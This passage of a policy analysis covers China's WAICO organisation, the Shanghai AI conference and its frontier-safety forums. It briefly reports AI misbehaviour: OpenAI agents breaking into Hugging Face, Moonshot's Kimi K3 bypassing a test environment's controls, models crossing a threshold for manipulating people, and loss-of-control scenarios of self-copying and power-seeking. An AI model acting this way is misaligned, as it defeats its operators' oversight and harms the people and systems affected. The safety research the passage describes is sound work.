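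Basu cites the precedent of China's Digital Silk Road programme, which exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to much of the developing world. Companies such as Huawei came to hold important positions in those countries' networks. He thinks China is now adding diplomacy to the exports, and that it will use WAICO to agree positions among members and then take those positions to the UN as a bloc. He also warns that Chinese language models might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest in every country where people use them.

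Critics also complain that WAICO duplicates the UN. Chinese documents call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, yet China set up a separate organisation in Shanghai just as the UN's Global Dialogue was starting work with all 193 member states. Caster calls this a strategy of "parallel institutions". He thinks WAICO wouldn't need to replace the UN, because its members could promote Chinese approaches there.

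The critics also point to how unequal the members are. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries together, including those outside WAICO, have about 10%. So when the Council discusses a technical standard, China will have most of the engineers who can write it and most of the machines to test it on. Members without specialists may well go along with China, even though each has a vote.

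I find this more persuasive as a possibility than as a description of events so far, because WAICO has not yet adopted a standard or run a project.

Chinese AI is also spreading without the organization. Teams in Uganda and Singapore have built national or regional language models on Alibaba's Qwen, though neither country is among the 37 known members. Open models also give China little control, because a country that has downloaded one can keep and retrain it. That would change if China held back its best models. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models, according to Chatham House.

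Other sceptics think WAICO will do very little. Tanner and colleagues report that unnamed experts at a Brookings Institution discussion in July 2026 called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. The experts also said it had few African participants, but ten of the 29 signatories are African countries. Blablová thinks it mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries. These critics partly disagree with Caster and Basu, because an organisation that does very little can't also be powerful, although WAICO could do little at first and gain power later.

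### The replies from China, the members and the UN

Chinese officials respond that developing countries asked for WAICO. Xi called it a response to "the call of the Global South", and Guo said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building and that more countries were welcome. The emphasis has changed since 2025, when Ma expected the organisation to begin with guidelines. If WAICO does put training and computing power first, the complaint about exporting rules becomes somewhat weaker. Blablová's version of the complaint would still apply, because in it the rules arrive with the equipment.

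Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security studies centre at a leading Chinese university, argued that WAICO strengthens the representation of the Global South. Formally, this is true, because members have votes in the Council, whereas governments at the High-Level Meeting have no formal say over the documents China issues.

Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, thanked China for its leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, Xinhua reported. But three weeks before signing, Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. A government that joins both is probably seeking the best terms it can get from each side.

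Brazil also works with both sides. Like Kenya, it took part in the G7's discussions in France in June and signed in Shanghai a month later. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) stresses joint research and unequal access to AI in its account of the organization. But China set up Forum Macao to promote trade with Portuguese-speaking countries, so this is not Brazil's own explanation for signing.

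China's best support against the charge that WAICO duplicates the UN's work is that Guterres welcomed the organisation in his speech in Shanghai. Xinhua placed his remark about a seat at the table immediately after that welcome, which makes it sound as though he meant a seat in WAICO rather than at the UN, but he did not assign the UN's role to WAICO.

Magliveras offers a more independent defence. He is scathing about the UN, whose work on AI he does not expect to produce binding law, and he is not surprised that others try to fill the gap. He thinks WAICO might adopt binding principles of its own and then bring them to the UN's discussions. Basu fears much the same process, and the two disagree about whether anyone better than WAICO is likely to carry it out.

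### How the United States, Europe and India have responded

The United States has responded mainly by building its own coalition. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan set a goal of countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and Basu notes that the plan offered little other diplomacy. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from the chips up. Pax Silica grew to 24 signatories in June, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth.

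American policy has also helped China's pitch. Basu describes budget and staff cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and an American withdrawal from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helped countries build their skills. Tanner and colleagues report that after Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the best American models. Blablová thinks such reversals could make China look like the steadier partner.

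The European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026. It already has a binding AI law, the AI Act, which Magliveras gives as a reason it will never be interested in WAICO. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The French president's AI envoy went to Shanghai in 2025, so the EU has not boycotted it entirely. Caster calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" and wants European governments to be more attentive.

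India may be absent from WAICO because of its long rivalry with China and its own ambition to speak for developing countries. It has shown interest in AI diplomacy elsewhere by signing the Bletchley Park declaration and hosting the New Delhi summit. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian foreign affairs magazine India's World, describes Beijing as an "aspiring architect of the global AI governance order", though this is the magazine's view and not an official position.

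### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The organization's first budget should help show how much influence China will have. If China pays most of it, or Chinese companies cover much of it through voluntary contributions, other members will find it hard to refuse what China wants, whatever the voting rules. A large Chinese share would not prove bad intent, because most members are poor and somebody has to fund the organization. The share would matter more if the money came with conditions, such as a requirement to buy Chinese equipment.

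Votes may reveal less than expected, because the Council has to seek consensus first and most disagreements will probably be settled in private. If the Council adopted a decision that China opposed, that would be strong evidence that the other members have a real say. A long run of unanimous decisions could mean agreement or deference, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Knowing the nationality of the Secretariat's head and senior staff would help outsiders judge China's influence, since these officials will draft most of what the Council sees.

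The standards WAICO recommends will be a clearer test of Chinese influence. The 2025 Action Plan backed three international standards bodies that include Western countries and companies. If WAICO recommends those bodies' standards, members can buy from any supplier that meets them. The critics will have been right about their main point if it instead recommends Chinese national standards, or tests that only Chinese laboratories can certify. The matching platform's list of suppliers offers a similar test, because a platform meant to help buyers should include American, European and Indian suppliers.

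Basu's prediction about the UN can also be tested. Many WAICO members already vote with China in the General Assembly, so agreement among them proves nothing. A better test is whether governments with a record of taking independent positions, such as Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, changed their positions on AI after they joined.

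## Whether the meeting helps with the risks of frontier AI

Many AI safety researchers care more about whether the meeting reduces the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, than about who gains influence in Shanghai. They worry about large cyberattacks, biological weapons built with a model's help, and "loss of control", in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

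Some observers think the meeting is useful because Chinese officials, Chinese laboratories and foreign researchers have few other places to discuss these risks. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended in 2025 and 2026, called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me" (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, also treated the speech as a sign that China wants to coordinate (*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

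Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference but got the impression that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as complying with government rules, and that regulators care mainly about politically sensitive content. He thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in China, but that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has a better chance.

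The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and standards bodies, while Graylin mostly describes companies and people close to the regulators. Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises more *anquan* may mean protection against runaway AI, hackers, or banned political content.

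### What the three texts provide on safety

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Human decision-making and supervision" as the basis for using AI to manage AI risks | "Controllability" as a general principle | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Testing | National testing systems based on risk levels; sharing of testing practice | Timely risk assessments, a testing system, and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments | Technical monitoring and management by risk tier, but no mention of testing models |
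| Emergency response | None | Shared information on threats and development of emergency response | Warning and emergency systems, plus global crisis mechanisms against terrorist and criminal misuse |
| AI agents | None | None | Defined authority, limits on behaviour, tracing of actions and risk alerts |
| Leading companies | Self-discipline norms for the industry | Dialogue and cooperation on safety among companies | Prudent research, "necessary guardrails" and safe deployment of frontier models |

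The 2026 text is the first of the three to mention frontier models or AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. Its point on agents is the most practical, because a company could cite the Statement as its reason for giving an agent a list of permitted actions, a log of what it did and an alarm for unusual behaviour. But the Statement doesn't identify any decision that an agent should never make.

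Point 8 assigns duties to "global leading AI enterprises" and connects frontier AI with threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. China probably had American companies in mind at least as much as its own. In September 2026 its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

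Both earlier texts called for the testing of AI, and the 2025 plan also called for more research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The 2026 Statement includes neither, and it doesn't mention that China wants countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. China hasn't withdrawn the earlier texts, so these omissions may only reflect a shorter document with other priorities.

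If a company discovers before release that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, under these texts it should be prudent and use guardrails. The texts don't set a level of capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. They also don't name anyone to check its results, or require it to report them to its own government or any other. None of the three texts mentions biological or chemical weapons.

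Xi went further than the Statement on loss of control. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", while the Statement has only the general line about human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, thinks this was his first known use of "loss of control" about AI specifically. She isn't sure he meant what safety researchers mean by it, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for reliance on domestic technology (DigiChina's *Forum*).

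### What researchers did and published in Shanghai

Most of the detailed work on severe risks has come from events around the conference rather than the government meeting. Much of what is known about these events comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. It organised several of them, so it has an interest in making them look important, although it has been fairly frank about what the official meetings failed to produce.

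Concordia AI ran a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July 2024. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio presented the interim findings of an international scientific report on AI safety and called for risk thresholds and early warning. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, suggested that developers devote 10% of their research effort to safety, and the law professor Ji Weidong suggested a third. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability. Concordia AI (2024) published videos of the speeches, but the speakers did not issue a joint text.

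The 2025 events were larger and produced more results. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised a three-hour plenary, the first main session at the conference to focus on safety. Eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked think tanks had launched CnAISDA, a network with no regulatory power, in Paris that February as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that an official from the state planning commission publicly confirmed at the plenary that CnAISDA's founders had government support.

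Yu Xiaohui warned at the plenary that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. He heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that also does safety evaluations and drafts standards, so he was closer to policy than most of the speakers. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, was also closer to policy than most. He warned in the main forum that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.

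Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also spoke on the opening day. According to Space War, he compared developing AI to keeping "a very cute tiger cub as a pet", whose owner has to make sure that it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. He proposed that national safety institutes share methods for keeping AI benevolent, since countries could do this without revealing how to make it more capable. Around the time of the conference, he met a deputy science minister and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official accounts of those meetings don't record which risks they discussed.

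Hinton had come to Shanghai a few days earlier for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, ran the dialogue with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute from 22 to 25 July, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Participants signed a "Shanghai Consensus", which is separate from the Shanghai Declaration and unconnected to any government. They warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They wanted developers to give safety assurances, governments to agree on verifiable red lines, and more research on AI that is safe by design.

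The statement's signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and a co-founder of Stepfun, a Chinese AI company. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* calls the statement the first global appeal of its kind. This overstates its novelty, because IDAIS had held three earlier dialogues and Concordia AI thought much of the content echoed their statements. The series doesn't depend on Shanghai, since the other dialogues took place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and, in April 2026, London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

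The most substantial publication of 2025 was a risk management framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Unlike the government texts, it gives each kind of danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, a "red line" that no model should cross and an earlier "yellow line" as a warning. In a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested 18 models from several countries, with Concordia AI doing the biological and chemical tests. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

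The laboratory continued this work in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a method for patching weaknesses automatically. But the laboratory also builds its own models, so it may one day have to judge its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions.

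In 2026 Bengio, Zhou and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke at Concordia AI's forum on frontier models and agents. Concordia AI also launched a new version of its risk monitoring platform, which initially tracked models from 15 developers worldwide. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold by August, and several models had crossed a key threshold. A Fudan University centre released a report on the risks of superintelligence.

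CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on testing and standards for more than 70 people, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attendees included conference delegates from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature a developer's safety work is. The organisers announced no agreement.

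These events support the claim that Shanghai is an unusual meeting place, but they also suggest its limits. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, out of more than 100 forums at the 2025 conference. American participation has fallen. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, noted that Hinton, Eric Schmidt and other prominent Western guests of earlier years were absent in 2026.

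Government officials have shown less interest in severe risks. At the 2025 ministerial meeting, Yin Hejun, the science minister, named technological monopolies and unequal access as major challenges, and Concordia AI noted that the official summary did not emphasise safety. Meanwhile, intended purchases at the fair rose 25% in 2026, according to China Daily.

China is not solely responsible for this. More than 1,500 submissions came in before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Graylin writes that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building. A host that wants developing countries to attend has good reason to put capacity building at the top of its agenda.

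### How Shanghai compares with the AI summit series

Four other government summits have dealt with frontier AI since 2023. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park and invited a fairly small group of countries, companies and researchers. Later hosts invited many more people and broadened the subject.

| Meeting | Who was invited | States that endorsed the text | What companies promised | Scientific or testing work |
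|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Selected governments, AI companies and researchers, including Chinese ones | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Several leading developers agreed that some governments could test models before release; China took no part in this | An international scientific report; new British and American safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A similar group; China attended the ministers' session | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers); the United States endorsed both texts and China neither | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised safety frameworks with risk thresholds | A network of government safety institutes, without China |
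| Paris, February 2025 | A much wider group | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States | No new joint promise on severe risks | First full edition of the scientific report, published just before |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Tens of thousands of people; the first host from the developing world | More than 80 countries, including China and the United States | Voluntary steps on usage data and on testing in more languages | Second edition of the report |
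| Shanghai, 2024 to 2026 | Guests of the Chinese hosts, from 102 countries and international organisations at the 2026 conference | No published list; China issued the texts, and the United States has not publicly endorsed them | Chinese companies updated a set of voluntary commitments in 2025 | Frameworks and tests by Chinese institutes; no joint testing by governments |

China and the United States have both endorsed two AI summit declarations, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi. The second endorsement meant little for joint governance. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and experts criticised that summit's declaration for lacking concrete pledges, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

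Seoul did better than Shanghai on company promises. The 16 companies agreed to set out in advance which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. These frameworks could still be weak, and companies could ignore them, but outsiders could now compare the companies' behaviour with their commitments. The number of companies with published frameworks more than doubled in 2025.

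The summits' scientific work also has a wider base. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). British officials provide the report's secretariat. Chinese researchers also take part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors.

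The Shanghai meeting's advantage is that it takes place every year in a country that builds frontier models, and senior Chinese officials attend it. Hinton met a Politburo member there, which a foreign researcher was unlikely to do at the New Delhi summit.

### What changed afterwards

#### Laws and official rules

China's rules on severe risks have developed alongside the Shanghai meetings, but the dates don't suggest that the meetings caused this development. In September 2024, two months after the Shanghai Declaration, an official Chinese safety framework included a loss-of-control scenario for the first time. In that scenario, future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The Declaration contains no such scenario. A revised framework a year later added a principle of "preventing loss of control". Both frameworks are non-binding guidance.

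China's internet regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, before the meeting. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Chair's Statement in July contained similar ideas, so China was sharing a policy it already had rather than adopting a new one because of the meeting. This could still be useful if other governments copied the policy.

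The regulator also released an initiative on the global governance of agents at the 2026 conference. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. By September China had a third version of its safety framework, and in October Concordia AI reported on draft AI laws by Chinese experts. Xi's attention probably helped prompt these steps, but so did the summer's incidents. OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and in August the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a British test environment, as The Straits Times reported. No public evidence shows that any other country changed a law because of the Shanghai texts.

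#### Company practice

The Chinese companies' safety commitments are the clearest case of the Shanghai conference affecting what companies promise. CAICT published them in December 2024 with 17 signatories. CnAISDA released an updated version at the 2025 conference with five more, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE. The signatories promised to have safety teams, test their models and take part in international discussions. The update gave more weight to "frontier" risks without defining them and dropped the earlier references to agents and robots.

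CAICT collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company did, so they are weak evidence of changed behaviour.

A newer document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), may prove more important. It deals with open models, which many leading Chinese developers release. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu, and five at Concordia AI. The Shanghai forums encourage this kind of cooperation, but Zhipu had promised a safety framework in Seoul in 2024, so the summit series has at least as strong a claim to the credit. Z.AI also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, and Moonshot limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Neither step has a known link to the Shanghai meeting.

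#### International testing

Nobody has yet set up the platforms for mutually recognised safety assessments that the 2025 Action Plan proposed. The British AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, but not under any arrangement made in Shanghai. Kimi's weights were due for public release in late July, and a foreign tester can examine an open model without the developer's help or China's permission. This benefit doesn't extend to models that Chinese companies keep private.

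There is some interest in going further. Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear safety. Guterres also called for "common approaches to testing, risk assessment, and responsibility" in his Shanghai speech, as UN India records. European standards officials attended a forum on AI standards at the 2026 conference, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026).

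A foreign government that wanted to act on this would first have to work out which Chinese body to contact. CnAISDA represents China in discussions with other safety institutes but can't order a company to hand over a model. In Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), Triolo and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, could not say whether the internet regulator, the state planning commission or some new body would end up in charge of AI safety. They had the same question about the United States. China and the United States opened a separate AI dialogue in May 2026, which lets them discuss testing directly rather than through the Shanghai meeting.
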